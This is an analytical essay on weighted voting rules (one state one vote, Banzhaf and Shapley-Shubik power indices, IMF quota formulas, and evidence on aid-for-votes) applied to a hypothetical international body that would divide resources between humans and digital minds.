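# Weighted voting formulas for a world body that sets resource terms with digital minds

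## The decision, the body, and how votes become power

Weighted voting is any rule under which some members of a body cast more votes than others. States use it where they differ too much in population or wealth for equal votes to satisfy them all, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Council of the European Union. The same difficulty would arise if humans came to share the world with minds that run on computers. The two groups would divide land, energy, computing power and the resources of space, and humans would have to decide who could agree to the terms on their behalf.

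The *allocation body* is a hypothetical body of states that would settle resource terms with digital minds on behalf of all humans. No such body exists at present, but states might found one. *Resource terms* are the rules that fix which resources go to humans, which go to digital minds, and on what conditions.

Governments have not come close to founding such a body. Caviola and Saad wrote in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) that they knew of no government or international governmental organisation with a plan for the possible emergence of digital minds. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It ended with a call to establish a global system for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal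 Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards, and who should set those safeguards.

Any claim about the allocation body is therefore inference. The voting formulas it might borrow are better understood, both from the record of the institutions that use them and from theorems about how votes combine.

### Digital minds and the size of their claims

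A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests of its own, whether it is an AI system or an emulated human brain. Researchers differ on which systems count. Caviola and Saad include only those capable of subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether the system feels anything. Shiller considers digital minds still "largely hypothetical".

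Some writers deny that digital minds could have any claim to resources. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, holds in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs are not conscious and that developers must keep them that way. Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that personhood for frontier AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and that even a conscious AI of the current kind would have the wrong sort of consciousness for it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion without relying on consciousness. It uses the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person as a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and a system that feels nothing might in principle have both. States would need an allocation body only if they took digital minds' claims to resources seriously, or if digital minds had gained enough bargaining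 power that states had to deal with them whatever the answer to the philosophical question.

If the claims do count, they could be very large, because some digital minds might get far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a being a *super-beneficiary*. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, which he meant as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers might build such a being, and they list nine ways it could come about. Three of these need few assumptions about the nature of well-being.

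Software copies quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow within years by a factor that would take humans centuries, as long as someone could pay for the hardware. If digital minds had votes, a state or a company could therefore manufacture voters. A digital mind also needs no food, housing or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its hardware to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human body. In their illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, a total of 120 months of life.

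Speed works differently because it costs money. A mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. A digital mind with double the hardware could therefore have about twice as much experience in the same calendar year, while doubling a human's income does not double their lifespan. The digital mind can keep benefiting from more resources long after a human would have run out of good uses for them.

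An ordinary principle of equal treatment leads to this problem, even without utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If every digital mind has as much right to it as every human, and digital minds multiply, an equal stipend must eventually fall below what a human needs to survive.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median respondent put the chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 at 20%, and by 2050 at 50%. Asked to assume that the first one arrived by 2040 as a machine-learning system, respondents gave a median of five years until all digital minds together had the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Answers varied widely, and the mean was 89 years even without those who said "never". Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Shiller estimates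 hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, based on expected demand and chip production, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude.

The surveyed experts mostly doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would account for much of total welfare within ten years. This is evidence against individual super-beneficiaries, at least early on. It has less force against the argument from numbers and low living costs, which works even if no digital mind can be happier than a human.

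### Three policies and a minimum share

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways to divide all resources. Policy A gives 100% to humans, Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries, and Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Someone who wants only to maximise total well-being prefers B but would find C about 99.99% as good. An ordinary human prefers A, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be more than 90% as desirable even from that standpoint, because digital minds could create so much wealth that a ten-thousandth of it would exceed all present wealth many times over. Before anyone knows which side will prevail, both have reason to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of C. Shulman and Bostrom regard this part of the problem as easier than finding an arrangement that still protects the weaker party after the other has outnumbered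 and outpaced it.

The attraction of C depends on that astronomical growth, which in turn depends on resources that lie mostly in space. It does not carry over to things in fixed supply. One ten-thousandth of the Earth's land, for example, is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Timor-Leste. An allocation body could hardly apply the same percentage to land, energy, computing power and distant galaxies.

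*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives some idea of what humans might insist on. Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively offer three minimum levels and say that the case for each is weaker than for the one before. First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe. Third, humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, "e.g. 10%", with a broad distribution.

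If each of eight billion people received a quadrillionth of the total, humans would together hold 0.0008% of it. Policy C would give them about twelve times that share, and the 10% example would give them a thousand times as much as policy C. Negotiators who all agreed that humans should keep "some" share could therefore still differ by a factor of more than ten thousand about its size.

### Two decisions

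The phrase "with a broad distribution" points to a second decision. An allocation body would decide how much humans keep as a whole, and also how to divide among them that share and the costs that come with the agreement.

If H is the human share of all resources and *s* is the fraction of H that goes to the people of one state, those people receive *s* × H. If every state's fraction stays the same, a larger H is better for each of them, and their delegates can agree to press for it. If H stays the same, one state can gain only if another loses, because the fractions must add up to one. This is why states may agree on the first decision and split on the second. The burdens of carrying out the terms add to the disagreement. Someone must give up land for data centres, go without electricity, or pay for inspectors to check that all sides keep the terms, and there is no reason to expect these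 burdens to fall evenly.

However, states may not agree on the first decision. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a few powerful countries, above all the United States and China, to produce most digital minds in the first decade. A state that hosts such minds, taxes their work, or has citizens who own them may gain from a smaller human share. Its fraction of the benefits would then change with H, and it would have a reason to disagree with the other states.

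The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in Rome in 1957, is a precedent for treating the two kinds of decision separately. It created the forerunner of the European Union, with six members. For ordinary matters, it gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, without tying votes to payments. For the budget of the European Social Fund, it used a different scale, which almost exactly matched the percentage each state paid into the fund: 32 votes each for France and Germany, 20 for Italy, 8 for Belgium, 7 for the Netherlands and 1 for Luxembourg.

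### Weights, thresholds and vetoes

Both decisions would use *two-tier voting*, in which citizens choose or instruct a delegate, who then casts all of the state's votes the same way. If 51% of a country's people favour a proposal and 49% oppose it, the delegate casts every vote in favour, and the total doesn't reflect the 49%. Those opponents could be part of a worldwide majority and still lose. Whether a formula is fair to states is therefore a separate question from whether it is fair to people.

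A member's *voting weight* is the number or share of votes it may cast. The *decision threshold* is the share of votes needed to pass a proposal. Voting theorists call this the quota, but that word has another meaning at the IMF. A member has a *veto* if no proposal can pass without its votes. Under a weighted rule, this happens when the other members' combined votes fall short of the threshold.

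*Voting power* is a member's chance of deciding the outcome, and it can differ from the member's voting weight. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives the example of a parliament with two parties that decides by simple majority. If one party holds 55% of the seats and the other 45%, the larger party has all the power.

### The Banzhaf index and the case of Luxembourg

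The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published the standard measure of voting power in 1946, while thinking about votes in the UN General Assembly. He also proposed that each state's votes should be proportional to the square root of its population. His work went unread for years. The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same measure independently in 1965, and the index is usually named after him.

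It rests on counting. With *n* members, each voting yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of yes-voters. Theorists call every such set a coalition, whether or not its members have ever spoken to each other. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is *critical* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Let η be the number of coalitions in which a given member is critical. Two measures follow:

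- the absolute measure, η / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that the member's vote decides the outcome when all coalitions are equally likely;
- the *Banzhaf index*, β = η / (sum of η over all members), which is the member's share of all the cases in which some member's vote is decisive.

The Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972 is small enough to work through by hand. The three large states had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, for a total of 17. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes to pass. The three large states had exactly 12 together, so they won with any combination of the smaller three, or with none of them, which gives eight winning coalitions. Two large states had 8 votes and needed both Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. That gives two winning coalitions for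 each of the three pairs of large states, which adds six more. No proposal could pass without at least two large states, so 14 of the 64 possible coalitions were winning.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Winning coalitions with it | Winning coalitions without it | Times critical (η) | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 12 | 2 | 10 | 23.8% |
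| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Luxembourg had a vote but no power. Its single vote could change the result only if the other members' votes in favour totalled exactly 11, one short of the threshold, and this was impossible because all their weights were even numbers. Yet Luxembourg appeared overrepresented, with a quarter of Germany's votes and, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński note, a two-hundredth of its population. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, write that the political scientists Steven Brams and Paul Affuso were probably the first to demonstrate Luxembourg's lack of power academically, in 1976, when the rule was no longer in force.

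A delegate from Luxembourg might not have noticed that the country had no power, because a member without power still ends up on the winning side in half of all possible votes by luck. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that Penrose's measure removes this luck. France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible votes. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 5/16, which equals France's 10 critical coalitions out of 32. The same calculation gives zero for Luxembourg.

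Small changes in the rules could change Luxembourg's power. It had none with a threshold of 12, but with the same weights and a threshold of 13 it would have been critical in four coalitions. Belgium and the Netherlands, which each had twice its weight, would also have been critical in four, and all three would have had an index of 11.1%. When the Council acted without a proposal from the Commission, the Treaty also required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy could not then pass a measure alone, and Luxembourg could be the fourth member they needed. This made it critical in one coalition and gave it an index of 1/42, or 2.4%.

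The Social Fund scale, which required 67 votes out of 100, produces an even odder result. Across its 64 possible coalitions, France and Germany each have 30.4% of the power. Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands each have 13.0%, although Italy had 20 votes and the Netherlands had 7. Luxembourg again has none. The founders had matched votes to payments with some care, but the threshold undid much of that match. Anyone proposing to weight votes in an allocation body by money, people or anything else would have to check for the same mismatch between votes and power.

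Only 14 of the 64 coalitions in the ordinary Council, or 22%, could pass anything. The sociologist James Coleman called this share the power of a collectivity to act. A high threshold protects members from decisions they dislike, but it also favours whatever happens without a decision. In an allocation body, digital minds or their owners could take up unclaimed resources while the delegates fail to agree.

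### Influence on the outcome, or a share of the prize

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a second index, about as common, in 1954. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the member whose arrival brings it to the winning threshold is pivotal. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. It equals the sum of *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! over every coalition of *s* other members that the member would turn from losing to winning, where *n* is the total number of members.

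For the 1958 Council, the Shapley-Shubik index gives the large states 23.3% of the voting power each, Belgium and the Netherlands 15.0% each, and Luxembourg zero. These figures hardly differ from Banzhaf's, and the two indices give similar results for many real bodies. But Kovács and colleagues computed both for an enlarged European Union and found a rare case in which they rank the member states differently.

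The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices look similar but measure different things, which Felsenthal and Machover regard as the source of much confusion. The Banzhaf index measures *influence power* (their "I-power"), a member's potential influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index measures *prize power* ("P-power"), the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) adopts the same definitions.

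If three voters have one vote each, then by symmetry each can expect a third of any prize, whether the rule is simple majority or unanimity. But each voter is decisive half the time under simple majority and only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Prize power measures only relative power, so it doesn't show that all three voters have less influence under unanimity.

Coleman objected in 1971 that there is usually no prize for the winners to divide as they please. Most votes decide whether a group takes some action, and the action brings its own consequences for everyone. Felsenthal and Machover agree. They add that the mathematics of the prize depends on a theory of bargaining among three or more parties that nobody has worked out convincingly, and they suspect that the notion may have no consistent mathematical form.

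The allocation body would face both situations. Its decision on the overall human share fits Coleman's description, because every state lives with the same H however it voted. Influence power is the natural measure for that decision. The division among humans, which states are most likely to quarrel over, looks much more like a purse. The prize model fits this division less well than influence power fits the first decision, because it lets the winning coalition take everything, and a founding treaty might well guarantee something to the losers.

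### What the indices leave out

Neither index takes account of which states are friends, share an interest, or always vote together. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this omission central to a sustained critique. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they argued that the indices either ignore governments' preferences or include those preferences in ways that produce unstable results. They also argued that no index can capture the procedures of European law-making, in particular who controls the agenda.

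Luxembourg's position under the Treaty of Rome shows that they had a point about procedure. The Council could accept a Commission proposal with 12 votes but could amend it only by unanimity. Luxembourg had no influence over acceptance but could veto any amendment. A power index for the acceptance vote alone misses that veto. Felsenthal and Machover answer that one can model the stages as a single composite rule and compute power for the whole. They say the long negotiation before a formal vote is in effect a series of straw polls held with the rule in mind, so the rule matters even when the final vote is a formality.

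Alliances are the harder problem. An example from Felsenthal and Machover shows how much they can change members' voting power. Under the 1958 rule, France and Germany each had a 31% chance of being decisive, and Belgium had a 19% chance. If the three had agreed always to vote together, they would have acted as a single member with ten votes and a 75% chance of being decisive. That is less than the sum of their separate chances, which is one reason not to add members' power together. Italy's chance would have fallen from 31% to 25%, and the Netherlands' would have risen from 19% to 25%, although neither country's number of votes would have changed.

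Felsenthal and Machover defend the indices as a way to judge constitutions. They concede that a calculation from the rules alone does not describe the actual power of known states on a known issue, but people write a constitution before they know the alliances that will form under it. Its drafters should therefore reason behind a "veil of ignorance", setting aside whatever they know about friendships and interests, and ask only what the rule itself gives each member. The result resembles equality before the law, which is worth having even though it does not make people equally successful. Felsenthal and Machover add that, over a long period, issues and governments change so much that treating all coalitions as equally likely may be the best estimate available.

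Garrett and Tsebelis rejected this in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999). They noted that their critics agreed that the indices cannot account for the institutional structure of the EU, and held that this alone defeated the research programme. They also attacked the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. The economist Max Albert objected on philosophical grounds to treating all coalitions as equally likely. That assumption rests on the principle that ignorance justifies equal probabilities, and Albert held that critics had been refuting that principle since the nineteenth century. Felsenthal and Machover grant that the principle can lead to contradictions in infinite cases, but they consider it safe for a vote among *n* members, which has only 2ⁿ possibilities. Their answer seems sound, but it shows only that the assumption is consistent, and the critics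 are right that it is unrealistic for any particular year.

Later work takes a middle course by treating known alliances as "a priori unions", groups of members that act together, and computing power again. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) does this for the IMF as it stood in March 2025, and concludes that no single index suits every case. Kovács and colleagues likewise report figures for blocs, such as France with Germany or the Nordic countries, as well as for single states.

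The founders of an allocation body would know more about its future alliances than the founders of the European Community knew about theirs. Nobody can name the alliances of 2060, but a division is already foreseeable between the few states likely to host most digital minds and the many other states. The founders would do well to calculate the power a formula gives each state twice, first with every coalition equally likely and then with the host states voting as a bloc, and to distrust any formula that looks fair only in the first calculation.

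## One state, one vote

The simplest formula gives every state the same voting weight, whatever its size, and therefore the same voting power. In a body of 193 equal members, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/193 under any decision threshold, so no member can have a vote but no influence, as Luxembourg did in 1958. The threshold does affect how often a member's vote decides the outcome. If all coalitions are equally likely, this happens about once in 17 votes under simple majority and about once in 865,000 under a two-thirds rule. Real states do not vote at random, so the second figure greatly understates their influence.

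### The rule in the UN Charter

Article 2(1) of the Charter of the United Nations bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Sovereign equality means that states have the same basic rights in international law and that none has legal authority over another. Article 18 gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. A two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is needed for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the UN's councils, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Other questions need a simple majority. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind with its contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it.

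Most Assembly resolutions are not binding. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow it to discuss and recommend. It can make binding decisions only about the UN's own affairs. It elects council members, adopts its rules of procedure, approves the budget and divides the expenses among the members. On the Security Council's recommendation, it also admits, suspends and expels states. Dividing the expenses is closest to what an allocation body does, but it covers only the UN's own bills.

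The UN's founders departed from equal votes where they wanted to bind states on matters of war and peace. Members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block any decision that is not procedural. *General assembly reforms to strengthen its effectiveness* traces the Assembly's equal votes to the uneven distribution of power at the time and to the Big Four's wish for a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives. If that is right, the great powers could accept equal votes in the Assembly because it could oblige them to do little. They might well refuse equal votes in an allocation body that could bind them.

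### The case for equal votes

The argument for the rule is that states are equal in law, small peoples need protection from large ones, and a formula that uses no numbers avoids disputes over them. The opposing view is that equality belongs to persons, and that states matter only because of the people in them. The Charter's preamble affirms the equal rights "of men and women and of nations large and small", so it does not settle which view is right.

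States are legally equal, but equal votes do not follow from that. The UN Charter combines sovereign equality with vetoes for five states, and the equally sovereign members of the IMF cast very unequal votes. Strict sovereignty would mean that nothing binds a state without its consent, which would give every state a veto and rule out majority voting. A defender of equal votes therefore has to add that states deserve an equal say, as persons do. This is plausible where each state has about the same stake, such as in deciding whether inspectors may enter without a government's permission. It is much less plausible for dividing land or energy, where a state's stake grows with the number of people who must live on its share.

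The argument that small states need protection is harder to dismiss, even for someone who cares only about persons. If votes followed population, India and China would have 35% of them and Tuvalu about 0.0001%. But one vote in 193 does little to protect Tuvalu unless dozens of other states vote with it. The UN Charter protects small states mainly through rights. Article 2(4) forbids force against any state's territory, and Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters that are essentially domestic. An allocation treaty could likewise guarantee every people a minimum that no majority could take away, without giving small states power over large ones. Equal votes also do nothing for people whose government is not a member. Taiwan has no vote, although its population of 23 million is larger than that of each of 133 UN members.

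The rule's best feature for an allocation body is that it doesn't depend on population or economic figures. A population formula needs a count of persons and an economic formula needs a measure of output, and digital minds might inflate both. Under equal votes, a country that ran a billion digital minds would still have one vote. States would still argue about who counts as a state, as they do over Palestine and Western Sahara, and a country might try to gain votes by splitting in two.

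### How few people could carry a vote

The table below adds up the populations of the smallest of the 193 UN members, using 2026 figures from Worldometer's *Population by country*. It compares them with the world total of 8.30 billion in *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED. Both sources are based on UN Population Division estimates. The calculation assumes that every member votes.

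| Result | Votes needed | Combined population of the smallest states that could do it | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by simple majority | 97 | 285.3 million | 3.4% |
| Pass by two-thirds | 129 | 726.9 million | 8.8% |
| Block a two-thirds vote | 65 | 78.0 million | 0.94% |

The seven most populous states contain 51% of humanity but have 3.6% of the votes. India has 1.48 billion people and Tuvalu has 9,362, so Tuvalu has about 158,000 times as many votes per person as India.

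Two-tier voting further lowers the share of humanity needed to pass a measure. If each delegate follows a bare majority at home, about 1.7% of humanity could carry a simple-majority vote in the body, and about 4.4% could carry a two-thirds vote.

These coalitions are limits rather than forecasts, because San Marino, Eritrea and Singapore have no obvious common cause. However, someone buying their votes would not need them to have one.

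### Aid and seats on the Security Council

The best-known evidence that votes can be bought comes from the Security Council, where ten temporary members serve two-year terms with one vote each. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they must find four more. Temporary members' votes can therefore be worth buying, even though they carry little power by the Shapley–Shubik index. The political scientist Barry O'Neill calculated that each permanent member has 19.6% of the power on that index and each temporary member less than 0.2%.

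*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid developing countries received while on the Council with the aid they received while off it, between 1946 and 2001. The model controlled for fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in a given year. Aid from the United States rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. For the typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

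Countries might win both seats and aid because they need more help or are becoming more prominent. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Security Council. A government campaigns for its seat years ahead and cannot know whether a crisis will fall within its term. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170% more, or about $45 million, in the busiest third. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, and it fell back after the country left the Council. Among UN agencies, UNICEF showed the clearest increase in aid, and all its heads since 1947 had been American.

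Some of these estimates are fragile. The 59% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the 8% for UN aid is not significant. The 170% depends partly on how the model treats years in which a country received no aid. Without those years it shrinks to about 40%, though it remains significant. *Foreign aid funnel?* later retested a related set of findings by checking whether invented histories of Council membership produced equally strong results by chance, and the findings mostly held up.

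A more basic objection is that aid for members is not the same as payment for votes. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, pointed out that donors could be rewarding a country's prominence, and that Council votes are too close to unanimous to show which explanation is right. Kuziemko and Werker had conceded that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses voting records from 1960 to 2015 to address this problem, and argues that the United States rewards friendly countries openly, through bilateral aid, and uses IMF loans for countries that the American public distrusts.

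Money may also affect votes in the General Assembly, although Kuziemko and Werker describe the older research on aid and Assembly voting as mixed. The Assembly elects the temporary members of the Security Council, and *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win. This is weaker evidence that votes are bought, since generous states may just be better liked.

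### The whaling votes

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a closer parallel to an allocation body, because it decides who may take a limited natural resource. Each member has one vote, none has a veto, and any country can join for a modest fee. Its decisions bind countries that remain members. In 1982 it voted to suspend all commercial whaling. Over the next two decades, Japan led the members that wanted to resume whaling, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed them. The Commission grew from 40 members in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and the new members that sided with Japan included Mongolia and Mali, which are both landlocked.

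Because these sides were fixed, Dippel could test directly how aid changed with votes. For each year from 1991 to 2006, Dippel counted a country as pro-whaling if it agreed with Japan on more than 75% of proposals, then compared how Japan and the three opposing donors changed their aid to the same country when it switched sides. Japanese aid was flat before a country joined Japan's bloc. It rose by about $9 per inhabitant in the year after the country joined and by another $9 the following year, then stayed about $18 above its earlier level.

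Aid from the three opposing donors ended up about $19 per inhabitant lower, but it had begun to fall three or four years before the switch. The donors may have punished countries for switching, or countries that were already losing their aid may have been more willing to join Japan. Dippel finds some evidence of punishment but cannot fully separate the two explanations. The Japanese result is less ambiguous, though it depends heavily on a few Caribbean islands. It also improves on earlier work such as Miller and Dolsak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007). When Dippel reran that study and another with standard statistical safeguards, the results of both disappeared.

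Japan has denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), Japan's alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, noted that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines. But India has almost 15,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 80 times as much per person, based on today's populations. That does not prove bribery, because small islands often receive generous aid for other reasons. Dippel's evidence is better because it tracks how aid changed after votes changed.

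Private individuals could also buy votes. According to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010), reporters from the *Sunday Times* posed as representatives of a Swiss billionaire who wanted anti-whaling votes, and secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes.

### The price of a majority

At $18 per inhabitant, the vote of Dominica, which has 65,500 people, would cost about $1.2 million a year. India's would cost nearly $27 billion, though the two votes would count equally. The votes of the 97 smallest UN members would together cost about $5 billion a year. Kuziemko and Werker's figure of $45 million per country in a busy year gives a similar total of $4.4 billion.

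Neither total is a forecast. The 97 include rich countries such as Norway and Singapore, which aid would not tempt, so a buyer would have to replace them with larger, poorer ones. Most members of the IWC have no commercial interest in whaling, so they give up little by selling their votes. Governments would presumably ask much more for votes on their own people's land and energy.

Even a high price may not protect humanity, because the states selling their votes bear so little of the loss. Suppose a proposal would cut the human share of resources and impose the same loss, *c*, on each of *N* people. A buyer who fully compensated everyone in the 97 smallest states would pay only 3.4% of the total loss, *Nc*, and the other 96.6% of humanity would receive nothing. Under a two-thirds rule, the buyer would pay 8.8%. It could pay less by satisfying only the governments of these states rather than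 their people.

The buyer could be a state that hosts digital minds, a company that owns them, or digital minds with wealth of their own. If digital minds create anything like the growth that Shulman and Bostrom imagine, such a buyer could probably afford the price many times over. Dippel concludes that a body might do better requiring a double majority, which also counts the populations that the votes represent.

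Defenders of equal votes can reply that large economies get their way under any rule. Yemen lost US aid after refusing to vote for force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Miller and Dolsak report that the United States pushed Japan into signing the whaling moratorium by threatening to close American fishing grounds to it. Neither kind of pressure depended on a voting rule that favoured small states, and a powerful state could still use both under a weighted formula. The reply is fair, but equal votes add another weakness, because they let a state that buys votes win with the consent of very few people.

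Secret ballots might make bribery harder, since a buyer could not check how the states it paid had voted. Yet Japan, which was accused of buying votes, proposed them at every IWC meeting from 2001 to 2006. To explain this, Dippel points to an opinion poll commissioned by the World Wildlife Fund, which suggested that whaling had little public support in most pro-whaling countries. Secrecy would protect their governments from their own voters, so they might sell their votes for less. A buyer could also get round secrecy by promising every poor state a payment if the proposal passed. The General Assembly already elects Security Council members by secret ballot, and generous donors still do better in those elections. In an allocation body, secrecy would also prevent citizens from learning whether their delegate had sold their share.

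Higher thresholds have a better record. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a simple majority for a declaration that criticised the Commission's debate as unscientific, but it never came close to the larger majority it needed to lift the moratorium. The higher threshold protected whales because it kept in place a rule that already protected them. For an allocation body, moving from a simple majority to two-thirds would raise the number of votes a buyer needs to pass a proposal from 97 to 129, but lower the number needed to block one from 97 to 65. Those 65 states could represent less than 1% of humanity. If digital minds or their owners were allowed to use unclaimed resources until the body acted, they would need to buy only the blocking votes. A high threshold would therefore be safe only if the founding treaty barred the use of those resources until the states had agreed on terms.

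## Votes weighted by economic size and contribution

The IMF and the World Bank give most of their votes to large economies, so no one could win control of either by buying the cheap votes of small states. Both also give rich countries a far larger share of the votes than their share of the world's population.

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members pays a subscription, its *IMF quota*. The preamble to the Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026) lists the quota's uses. The quota determines how much a member must contribute and, together with basic votes, how many votes it has. It also guides how much the member may borrow and determines its share when the IMF issues special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency.

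### The quota formula of 2008

A formula agreed in 2008 guides the quotas. G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note from Brazil's year chairing the G20 group of large economies, explains its parts. Every variable is country *i*'s share of the total for all members:

CQSᵢ = *k* × (0.50 Yᵢ + 0.30 Oᵢ + 0.15 Vᵢ + 0.05 Rᵢ)^0.95

CQS is the *calculated quota share*, and *k* is a constant that makes all the shares add up to 100%. The variables are:

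- Y, a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, both averaged over three years;
- O, openness, which is everything a country pays to and receives from abroad for goods, services, income and transfers;
- V, variability, the standard deviation of current receipts and net capital flows, meant to indicate how likely a country is to need a loan;
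- R, official reserves of foreign currency, gold and SDRs, plus the country's reserve position in the IMF.

A hypothetical country with 4% of the members' GDP at market rates and 6.5% at PPP has a blended GDP share of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 5%. If it also has 3% of openness, 2% of variability and 6% of reserves, the sum in brackets is 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 4%. Raising 0.04 to the power 0.95 gives 0.047, or 4.7%. This step raises every member's figure, so the constant *k* scales them all back down, and this country ends up near 4% again.

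The exponent is meant to narrow the gap between large and small members, but it does so only slightly. If one country's sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is still 79 times as large.

The choice of variables matters much more. Openness and variability make up 45% of the formula, and G20 Brazil observes that they mostly favour advanced economies. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) adds that openness double-counts flows across borders. For example, an engine counts once when it crosses a border to be fitted into a car, and again when it crosses back inside the car. An IMF review in 2013 concluded that variability was a poor guide to a country's need for loans and largely duplicated openness. Variability stayed in the formula because members could not agree on which variable should take over its 15%.

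The IMF's formula does not include population. According to G20 Brazil, some members and civil society groups have proposed adding it, but the idea never gained enough support for IMF staff to study it.

### From quotas to votes

A member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus its *basic votes*, which are the same for every member. The IMF's Articles of Agreement, its founding treaty, set all basic votes together at 5.502% of the total. If *q* is a member's actual share of quotas and *n* is the number of members, then

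share of votes = 0.94498 *q* + 0.05502 / *n*.

With 191 members, the last term adds 0.029 percentage points to each member's share of the votes. The IMF lists the US quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which yields 829,942 votes. The quota is about 17.4% of the total, which gives the US 16.5% of all votes under the equation.

Tuvalu's quota of SDR 2.5 million gives it 25 votes, and its basic votes add about 1,450. As a result, the United States has about 560 times as many votes as Tuvalu, rather than 33,000 times as many. Because the United States has about 37,000 times as many people, Tuvalu has about 65 times as many votes per person. However, Tuvalu's votes give it little influence because they make up only 0.03% of the total.

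Basic votes made up 11.3% of the total when the IMF began. Their share shrank to about 2% because quotas grew while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. The 2008 reform raised the number of basic votes and fixed their share of the total. Colodenco and colleagues recommend increasing basic votes again.

The World Bank also combines basic votes with votes tied to money. The table gives approximate shares for its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), beside those for the IMF.

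| Member | IMF votes | World Bank votes | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | about 16% | 4% |
| China | 6.1% | about 6% | 17% |
| India | 2.6% | about 3% | 18% |
| The 25 low-income countries together | about 2% | 2% | about 9% |

Economic size alone does not explain countries' shares of IMF votes. Colodenco and colleagues point out that China has over 18% of world GDP at PPP and 6.08% of the votes, while Japan has 3.5% of world GDP and 6.14% of the votes.

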